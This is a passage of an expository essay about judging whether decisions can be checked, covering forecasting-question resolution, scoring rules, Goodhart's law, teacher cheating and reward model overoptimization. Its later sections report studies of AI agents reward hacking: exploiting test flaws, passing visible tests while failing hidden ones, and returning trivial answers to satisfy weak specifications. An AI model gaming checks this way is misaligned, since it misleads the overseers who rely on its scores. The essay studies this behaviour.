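Records from real use avoid some of these problems but can have other gaps. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex project accepted between April 2025 and June 2026, to estimate how much work they would have taken without AI. The data suit that purpose but would be a poor measure of how often AI-assisted changes are good enough, because they leave out every change the project rejected.

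### Can people learn in wicked fields?

One objection to the labels "kind" and "wicked" is that they are too coarse and lead people to dismiss whole fields. Cedric Chin's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, published on Commoncog, distinguishes wicked fields from ill-structured ones, where the same concept looks very different from case to case, as "competitive advantage" does in business. People can still learn in an ill-structured field if they can find out how their decisions turned out.

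Conversely, a regular field can have a wicked learning environment. In an example Chin takes from Hogarth's 2001 book, emergency room doctors treat diseases that have valid signs, but they rarely see what happens to their patients because other doctors take over the care. A hospital could make this environment kinder by telling these doctors how their patients fared. Investors do something similar when they record their decisions and reasons, then review them once the results are in.

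Research on naturalistic decision making, Klein's field, also shows that people can develop skill in complicated settings. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and found that they used a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

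The objection holds for whole fields, and Hogarth and colleagues say that the kindness of a learning environment is a matter of degree. But better arrangements can only supply feedback that exists. Keeping a journal doesn't make a five-year outcome arrive sooner or reveal how a rejected candidate would have performed. The nurses' success fits the two conditions well, since sick infants show real signs and a blood test soon shows whether a nurse was right.

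This research also has a weakness in how it identifies experts. Kahneman and Klein say that studies of naturalistic decision making most often rely on the judgment of colleagues, because few jobs have anything like a chess rating. Colleagues can often tell good decision-makers from mediocre ones, but they see the same misleading outcomes as everyone else, which is how the typhoid physician could have an excellent reputation.

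## What forecasting questions show about settling outcomes

To score a track record, someone must first settle how each past case turned out. Forecasting platforms do this routinely. On Metaculus, people estimate the chances of future events. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, they trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone eventually has to resolve each question, which means declaring the answer. Between November 2022 and September 2026, people traded in 2.37 million Polymarket markets, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026). Experience with resolving questions helps in judging a decision's resolvability, the degree to which criteria written in advance can later settle whether it succeeded.

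### Writing a question that someone can settle

A resolvable question needs an event, a deadline, a source and rules for odd cases. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the event is at least 2,000 measles cases in the United States in 2025, the deadline is 31 December, and the source is the CDC, the US public health agency. The rules for odd cases might cover what happens if the source stops publishing, as happened with another of the paper's questions when a US government shutdown halted data collection.

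Question writers can't easily foresee every odd case. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but Polymarket's system allowed only one outcome to count as true.

Forecasters use the clairvoyance test to find unclear wording. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will Waymo expand to London?" fails because, as FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out, "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger in a driverless car, and these could come months apart.

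"Will the reform work?" fails too. Suppose the reform is that a county court starts texting defendants to remind them of their court dates. A resolvable version might be:

- **Event:** fewer than 12% of the defendants released before trial in 2027 miss a court date.
- **Source:** the court's annual report.
- **Deadline:** 30 June 2028.
- **Odd cases:** if the court changes its definition of a missed date, the old definition applies. If no report appears by the deadline, the organizers annul the question, meaning that they close it without an answer.

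The new question has a clear answer, but it isn't quite the same as the original. The rate could fall below 12% because the police arrested fewer people likely to miss court, even if the reminders did nothing. It could also fall from 20% to 13%, a large improvement that would count as a failure. The new question also doesn't cover whether defendants kept their jobs or committed new crimes.

Metaculus makes a similar trade when it suggests that question writers replace "When will the United States collapse?" with a question about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Anyone could look up that score, but it could fall a long way without the country collapsing.

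### How often questions fail

Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. One was Metaculus's own question about when an AI program would make better Metaculus forecasts than humans.

Polymarket settles most questions through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, it stands. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and those who have staked more tokens get more weight. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found disputes in 558 of 140,582 Polymarket events, or 0.4%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that people dispute about 1.5% of proposed answers across all of UMA.

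These rates probably understate how many questions are unclear. The 140,582 events include some that were still open and could later be disputed. Challenging an answer also takes money and effort, so people may not bother when little is at stake.

In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July, and then disputed the outcome. The market would resolve "Yes" if a photograph or video showed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June, with a "consensus of credible reporting" as the source (The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*). On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several major news outlets called the outfit a suit, but some traders disagreed because he wore no tie and the pieces didn't match.

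In the final vote, 93% of the voting power went to "No", and the market closed on that answer on 8 July after $242 million of trading, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. Traders accused large token holders of manipulating the result, which UMA's co-founder denied. The result was consistent with a decision in May, when UMA voters ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit (The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*).

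The rule had a deadline and a source, but it didn't define "suit" or specify how many news reports counted as a consensus, so even a clairvoyant who had seen every photograph of the summit would have had to ask what those terms meant. Later that year, traders disagreed over a $59 million market on whether Polymarket's own US platform would go "live", because the company had opened it only to a small group of testers (Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025)).

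Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict disputes from the wording of the rules. The best model was right 57% of the time on a set where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting news reports, and not from unclear wording. This conclusion seems too strong, because a model can fail to detect an ambiguity. The suit dispute depended on both a vague word and an outfit that fell between the word's possible meanings.

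### Questions written and resolved by AI

Bosse and colleagues had language models draft 14,073 forecasting questions from news articles and company reports. Other models removed duplicates and questions that seemed vague, trivial or hard to check, which left 1,499, about 11% of the drafts. A team of AI agents later searched the web to resolve the remaining questions.

To measure the errors, a human expert carefully resolved 100 of the questions, taking an average of 13 minutes each. Three of the 100 had no valid answer. The AI agents had made four mistakes, as they gave two wrong answers and failed to annul two questions. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all the questions need annulling and that the agents get 4.9% wrong.

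With only 100 questions checked, the true figure behind the 3.9% could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it may not be better than Metaculus's 8%. The AI-written questions also had to resolve within about three months, which leaves less time for something unexpected to happen.

The agents had particular trouble settling questions about events that didn't happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, the news would have covered it, so a lack of news is good evidence that it didn't. But a lack of news is only weak evidence that the US Treasury didn't add five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list. Someone has to search the list to settle that, and the agents often failed to use such databases.

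Kota's results were worse. Three models resolved 1,189 Kalshi questions using the same packet of search results, and their combined answers were right 83.4% of the time. Always answering "No" would have been right 59% of the time. The models were smaller than the ones Bosse and colleagues used and could not search beyond the packet, which may explain much of the difference.

Agreement between the models helped identify which questions were easy to settle. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those, which implies that they were right on only about 71% of the rest. Letting the models debate lowered their overall accuracy to about 76%, because models that had been right switched to wrong answers that others gave confidently.

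Wen and colleagues also found that the best model matched the final vote in 89.6% of 259 disputed markets. But this measures agreement with the token holders who voted, so a model that called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit would count as wrong.

### Scoring forecasts once the answers are in

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, being a squared error, has this property. If an event has probability p and someone forecasts f, the expected score is

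p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Lower scores are better. Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f = p. For a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, the table compares the Brier score with a simpler rule that uses the plain difference between forecast and outcome.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
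| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the simpler rule, the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Under the Brier score, exaggeration makes the expected score worse.

In Bosse and colleagues' set, 29% of the questions resolved "Yes", so forecasting 29% on every question would have scored 0.207. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, scored 0.134.

Proper scoring rewards forecasters for honestly predicting how a question will resolve, and the resolution may differ from what happens. If forecasters had received Brier scores on the suit question, someone who was sure the outfit was a suit but expected the token holders to vote "No" would have done best by forecasting "No". Similarly, if the people who judge a decision make predictable mistakes, a scored forecaster has a reason to forecast their judgment, including the mistakes.

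### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Some forecasts take decades to resolve. In the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues, forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, and the error grew 2.5 times as fast for forecasts about borders as for those about nuclear weapons.

The old questions could still be settled because they were worded fairly precisely. To count as a nuclear power, a country had to declare that it had nuclear weapons and carry out at least one verifiable test explosion. This left room for argument about India, which had exploded a device in 1974 but did not test again until 1998. Tetlock and colleagues therefore rescored the forecasts as if India had already been a declared nuclear power in 1988–93. The average five-year scores stayed at 0.02 for specialists and 0.03 for others. Changing the verdict on the border between China and India raised the 25-year scores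 from 0.15 to 0.17, with about the same increase for both groups.

Rescoring like this can show whether a dispute matters. If the conclusion is the same under either verdict, nobody needs to settle it. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose topics that change slowly and leave public evidence. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. An essay by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that even precise forecasts can become uncheckable, for example if a government agency stops measuring the quantity they predict.

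Other questions from 1997 are still open, including whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2047 or by 2097. Specialists in nuclear proliferation scored better than other forecasters on this question for the first 25 years, but those scores depend on a single event that didn't happen. Their record doesn't help much with the longer forecasts, because the two groups gave almost the same probability of nuclear use within a century (40% for specialists and 42% for others).

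### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward careful forecasts when nobody can check the answer in time, or ever. Organizers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two groups, and score each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that if forecasters expect the other group to be well informed and unbiased, their best guess about that group's median is also their best guess about the truth.

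When forecasters are scored on agreement, any shared answer can earn a good score. Suppose three people each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if they all agree. They could all say 500 million after careful modelling, or all say zero without doing any work. Either way, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if one of them will always do the careful work, and the others know this and expect such work to lead to the same answer, they have to do it too.

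Karger and colleagues also discuss how forecasters might depart from their real beliefs. They might expect the other group to be biased, ignore information that the other group lacks, or secretly agree on answers with a friend in that group. Large groups make private information less of a problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

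#### Two tests

In the first test, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, that would be known within four weeks. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of "superforecasters", and the third by lottery. Superforecasters are people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the full range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the one rewarded for accuracy.

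This result is encouraging, but it doesn't fully test the method. The superforecasters could win prizes for accuracy, so participants were trying to match people who had a reason to find the truth. That reason disappears if nobody will ever learn the answer. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) likewise describes the setup as closer to a different method, which uses a trusted estimate in place of the outcome.

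In the second test, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen expert forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or sets of policies. The teams couldn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check most of these estimates, because they concern policies the government didn't adopt. The forecast of total deaths in 2020 without a policy change is checkable. Its median was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. Close agreement between two teams can therefore occur even when both make a large error.

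In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, but the differences were small on average.

Organizers of a later tournament on existential risks, such as human extinction, also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the 20% who did this best put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the 20% who did it worst put it at 7%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the better predictors may have understood the opposing arguments better. But people with typical views may find it easier to guess what others think, so the difference is weak evidence that the lower estimate is right.

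Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, and that four months of exchanging arguments barely changed either group's views.

### Measuring how resolvable a decision is

Decision-makers can borrow the forecasters' method by writing down, before they decide, what would later count as success. This makes it harder to change the standard once they know the result. Here is how this method might look for the four recurring decisions.

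| Decision | Criterion written in advance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a patch | Within 90 days, maintainers trace no reported fault to it | Faults that take longer to find |
| Hire a candidate | After a year, the person is still in the job and the supervisor rates them "good" or better | Work the supervisor doesn't notice |
| Approve a drug on early data | Within five years, a randomized trial shows longer survival | Better quality of life without longer survival |
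| Release a defendant | The defendant attends every court date, with no new arrest before the case ends | Crimes that lead to no arrest |

The next step is to try the criterion on past cases. Suppose two people independently review the records of 100 past hires. They reach the same verdict on 84 and opposite verdicts on 8. For the remaining 8, at least one reviewer finds that the records don't settle the question, perhaps because the employee moved to another department. The unresolved share (8%) and the rate of agreement on the rest (84/92 = 91%) together measure resolvability.

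High agreement means less when most cases have the same answer. If two reviewers each judge 90% of hires successful, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases even if they assigned their verdicts at random. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. If the reviewers actually agree on 91% of cases, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

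The reviewers should work separately, since Kota's models did worse after debating. They should also differ from each other, because similar reviewers can make a criterion look easier to apply than it is. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of one model, giving two the same instructions and the third different ones. The first two disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third on at least 100. None of the three annulled any questions, although some of the questions had no valid answer.

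#### Where the comparison with forecasting stops

A hiring decision determines which candidate's first year in the job we can observe, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. So even if the person hired meets the criterion, that doesn't show they were better than the other candidates.

Comparing forecasts for each option doesn't necessarily solve this. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. Forecasters might expect more deaths with the requirement, even if they think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to act when an epidemic is bad. The organizers of the 2020 tournament therefore told forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same, which makes the question clearer but no easier to resolve.

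Precise wording can also replace the question that mattered with one that is easier to settle. An employer who counted a hire as a success if the person completed the induction course could settle almost every case, but would learn very little about the person's work.

One remedy is to choose questions by how much their answers would change someone's mind. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk. They then estimated how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction.

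An employer could compare criteria in a similar way. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 60% chance that a new employee will do valuable work over the next five years. Learning whether the employee completed the induction course might change this to 61% or 55%, while learning the supervisor's rating after a year might change it to 75% or 30%. The rating is a better criterion because it could change the estimate more, even if reviewers disagree about it more often.

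## When the decider can aim at the check

One criterion suggested above counts a hire as a success if, after a year, the supervisor rates the new employee "good" or better. Suppose the supervisor also chose the candidate, and the company starts paying supervisors a bonus for each successful hire. Supervisors will probably give more "good" ratings, whether or not the new employees are any better. The decision and the check haven't changed, but the check is now less informative because the decider gains by passing it. How checkable a decision is therefore depends partly on who makes it and whether they benefit from passing the check.

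In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

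### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a measure and a goal can come apart:

- Regressional: the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
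- Extremal: strong selection reaches cases unlike the ones in which the measure worked. The tallest people in the world may owe their height to a medical condition that makes running difficult.
- Causal: the person using the measure changes the system that made it informative. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build a windmill, but many windmills in one place slow the wind.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals responds to the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

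The regressional effect is unavoidable but fairly mild. If a test score is ability plus random error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is on average 10 points above average in ability. Candidates with higher scores are therefore still better on average. With the other mechanisms, a higher score can mean a worse result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how likely very large errors in the measure are (the tail of the error distribution).

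Of the ways a measure can fail, only the adversarial mechanism requires someone who responds to the measure. Surrogates such as the suppression of irregular heartbeats can fail without any gaming. But rare flaws in a check matter much more when more effort goes into scoring well. If an essay grader works well except that one essay in 1,000 has an oddity that earns it a perfect score, a student who writes one essay has a 0.1% chance of benefiting. A system that writes 1,000 essays and submits the one with the highest score has a 63% chance, even if nobody intends to cheat.

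### Rewarding the part of a job that shows

Deciders can also pass a check by neglecting whatever it doesn't cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drill the tested skills instead of teaching curiosity and creative thinking.

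In a simple version of their model, a teacher spends x hours a week on tested skills and y hours on untested ones. The teacher enjoys teaching, so each hour is worth 15 units to them, but hours become more tiring as they add up. One more hour on tested skills costs the teacher x + y/2 units of effort, and one more on untested skills costs y + x/2. The school adds a reward of r units for each hour on tested skills, paid through test scores. The teacher adds hours until the cost equals the gain:

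x + y/2 = 15 + r and y + x/2 = 15.

The last two columns of the table give the value to students, counting an hour on tested skills as 1.

| Reward r | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value if untested hours are worth 1 | Value if untested hours are worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 38 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 36 |

A stronger reward makes the teacher work longer and raises test scores in both cases. But for every four hours the teacher adds on tested skills, they cut two on untested ones, so the reward harms students if an untested hour is worth more than twice as much as a tested one. The school can't tell from the test scores whether it is.

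If the teacher cares only about total hours and not how they are divided, any reward for tested skills draws all the effort away from untested ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in that case, if the untested skills are essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even when the tested skills can be measured perfectly. They think this is why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time while commercial building contracts often do, since commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. When the tasks help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, there is more reason to reward test scores.

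In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a variant in which the second activity is manipulation, which raises the measure but has no value. Suppose *e* units of either activity cost the worker *e*²/2. If the employer pays *a* per unit of measured output, the worker does *a* units of real work and *a* units of manipulation, and the total gain net of effort costs is *a* − *a*². Paying the full value of measured output (*a* = 1) would be best if manipulation were impossible, but here it reduces the gain to zero, and the best rate is *a* = 1/2.

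Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, which set demanding sales targets for its branch managers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

### How often teachers cheated in Chicago

Scandals like this one don't show how common gaming is, but Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) estimated it for Chicago's public schools, using grade 3 to 7 students' answers to each question on standardized tests between 1993 and 2000. Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that a teacher or administrator had changed or supplied answers. The first was an unusually large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year. The second was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many students giving identical answers to a run of questions, or getting hard questions right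 and easy ones wrong.

Suspicious answers and unusual score changes can each appear by chance, but in honest classes the two are almost unrelated. Jacob and Levitt measured this weak relationship among classes with unremarkable answers and used it to predict how many of the classes with the most suspicious answers would also have unusual score changes. They attributed the excess to cheating. For example, if they predicted 60 such classes and found 260, about 200 probably cheated. They estimated that cheating occurred in 4–5% of Chicago classrooms a year.

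Cheating increased when the stakes rose. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if too few students reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back students with low scores. By the strictest definition, cheating occurred in 1.1% of classes on any given test. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy by about 0.65. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

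In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting selected classes a few weeks after the original exam, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating.

| Classes | Reading gain since 2001, original test | Reading gain since 2001, retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

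Any group chosen for high scores tends to score lower on a second test, so a drop among the suspected classes wouldn't be convincing evidence of cheating by itself. But the classes with large gains and normal answers kept their gains in reading and most of their gains in maths. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003), the retest covered 117 classrooms, and the school system investigated 29 of them.

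The method mostly catches blatant cases. In simulations where someone corrected six answers for half the students in a class, it flagged fewer than 60% of the classes. It wrongly flagged 2% of simulated classes where good teaching had produced the same improvement. The true rate of cheating was therefore probably higher than 4–5%.

### Optimizing against a reward model

AI developers create a similar incentive during training. People can't judge every answer a language model produces, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when this second step goes too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs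 of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. One method they tested was best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method the gold score followed

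R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the system originally produced. The constant α sets the early gain and β the later loss. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried. Regressional error of the simple kind described above can't explain the fall, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly.

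More data allows more optimization, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization adds risk without adding gain. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with a much larger gold model closely, explaining 97–99% of the variation.

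Reward models still have many weaknesses to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs containing a good answer and one designed to exploit a flaw in the scoring. Depending on the model, the good answer scored higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models weren't always better, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of flaw.

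### Reward hacking by AI agents

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without doing what the score is meant to measure. A comparison cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests that training for rewards can make it more common. On one test of tool use, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while a variant with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the tasks and checks were the same for both.

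In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents data-analysis tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop from public to hidden data was 25 percentage points in those runs and 0.5 points in the others. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. Warning the agents against shortcuts lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 points, and in most hacked runs the agents showed signs of recognizing the problem.

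In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the instructions required. Almost every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often far lower. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap.

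Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench. But across five sets of agent tasks, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that confirmed reward hacking generally increased with successive model releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These results seem to conflict, probably because the studies count different things. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as reward hacking, but a weak model can also produce a gap by honestly building parts that don't fit together. A stronger model could make fewer such mistakes and still exploit more of the flaws it finds. The rates in both studies also depend on how many flaws the tasks contain.

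### The given and the intended specification

Formal verification can also have these problems, even though a computer checks the whole proof. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. If the verifier accepts a program, the program satisfies the given specification, the formal requirements written in the file. But the verifier can't detect whether these differ from the intended specification, which is what the user wants the program to do.

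In one of Tan's tasks, the given specification required only that the answer not be negative. The model's program always returned 0, and the verifier correctly accepted it. In another, the specification already contained a formula for the answer, so the model only had to call it. Mathematicians can also write a formal statement weaker than they intended, as the Lean examples showed. Reinforcement learning makes such mistakes more harmful, because a model that gets full reward for returning 0 learns to do it again.

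Tan then had another AI model rate how faithful, leaky and difficult each task was, removed the poor ones, and trained again. The table gives the average reward on tasks held out from training.

| Training run | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |

These results suggest that the original 53.9% did not measure how well the model could write verified programs, but they do not show that hacking accounts for the whole drop to 9.7%. The filtered tasks came from a wider collection and excluded trivial ones, so they were harder for an honest programmer too. Tan looked for hacking in only five held-out tasks at each stage. The drop from 24.7% to 9.7% also needs another explanation, because it happened after filtering and the reward on the training tasks fell as well. A later system verified 31.1% of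 the held-out filtered tasks, but it used a larger model and had up to four attempts at each, with the verifier's error messages to help.

### What makes a check harder to game

One remedy is to use outcomes that the decider can't influence. The Chicago retest did this by preventing teachers from handling the test. In *Maco-RL* (2026), developers found agents copying existing solutions from their working environment, so the developers removed those solutions and protected the test files from changes. Such measures make the score more trustworthy, but they don't necessarily change what the decider tries to do. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on new problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

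Another remedy is to keep some checks out of training, as SpecBench did with its hidden tests. A hidden check gradually becomes a target if people use it to choose between systems. Say a company trains 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the best hidden score. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the winner's score will be about 3.7 points too high, on average. The company needs fresh tests to find out how good the winner is. Hidden tests also can't correct a faulty specification if they are based on it.

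Comparing a check with later real results is often the most convincing way to tell whether it was gamed, because gaming usually doesn't improve those results. Jacob and Levitt used this comparison when they looked for gains that disappeared the following year. The comparison works only if the later result is independent too, and they note that the next year's teacher might also cheat. It can also take years, as with survival data for a new drug.

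Employers can also reduce the reward for passing the check. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another worker the rest, with weak rewards. The closest equivalent in AI training is to stop optimizing earlier. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving far from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that behaviour.

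### Recording robustness in a rating

A rating could record robustness as the gap between the score on the check and an independent measure, along with the change in that gap as the decider optimizes harder. The invented numbers below show what an entry for AI-written patches might contain.

| Training on the visible tests | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | 1 point |
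| Moderate | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Heavy | 97% | 64% | 33 points |

Moderate training raises the visible score by 30 points and the hidden score by 21, so about 70% of the apparent improvement is real. Heavy training raises the visible score by another 17 points but lowers the hidden score by 6. The visible tests are therefore a useful check after moderate training but become misleading after heavy training. The measurability gap is based only on costs, so it would not reflect this difference.

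The entry should also describe how the gap was measured. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking include the number of independent runs, whether the system could inspect the tests, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues once the flaw is fixed. Honest errors in either set of tests can also create a gap, so a comparison group with no reason to game the check helps. In Chicago, the randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 points on the reading retest, while the suspected classes lost 16.2.

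For the other recurring decisions, the independent measure is harder to get. An employer could ask someone who doesn't know who made the hire, and has no bonus at stake, to evaluate samples of the new employee's work. A judge rated on how many released defendants miss court can improve the score by releasing fewer people, so the independent measure would also have to cover the defendants kept in jail. If nobody has an independent measure, the rating should record robustness as unknown. A high score on the check is then weak evidence, especially for an AI system trained on that check.

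## When people disagree about what counts as correct

Even a check that nobody can game needs a standard of correctness, and people may disagree about that standard. A decision is contested if people who knew all the facts would still disagree about whether it was right. If the facts would settle the question but nobody has them, the answer is unknown rather than contested. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) illustrates the difference with a painting. Two people who argue about whether the artist used oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, so examining the paint could settle the matter. But they could know everything about the picture and still disagree about whether it is a work of art.

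Most decisions involve some of each.

| Decision | Fact that may be unknown | Dispute that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a patch | Does it contain a hidden fault? | Is faster code worth making it harder to read? |
| Hire a candidate | How would the rejected candidates have done? | How much should helping colleagues count against individual output? |
| Approve a drug on early data | How much longer do patients live? | Are two extra months worth severe side effects? |
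| Release a defendant | Would this person commit a crime? | How many harmless people may a court jail to prevent one crime? |

### Essentially contested concepts and wicked problems

The philosopher Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, inevitably produce endless disputes about their proper use. He imagined a sport like skittles with no points and no judges, in which the team that plays best is the "champion". Some teams specialize in speed and others in direction or spin. Each team's supporters sincerely believe that it plays best, and no general rule can settle which team does.

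Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It expresses approval of an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts differently.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in unpredictable ways.
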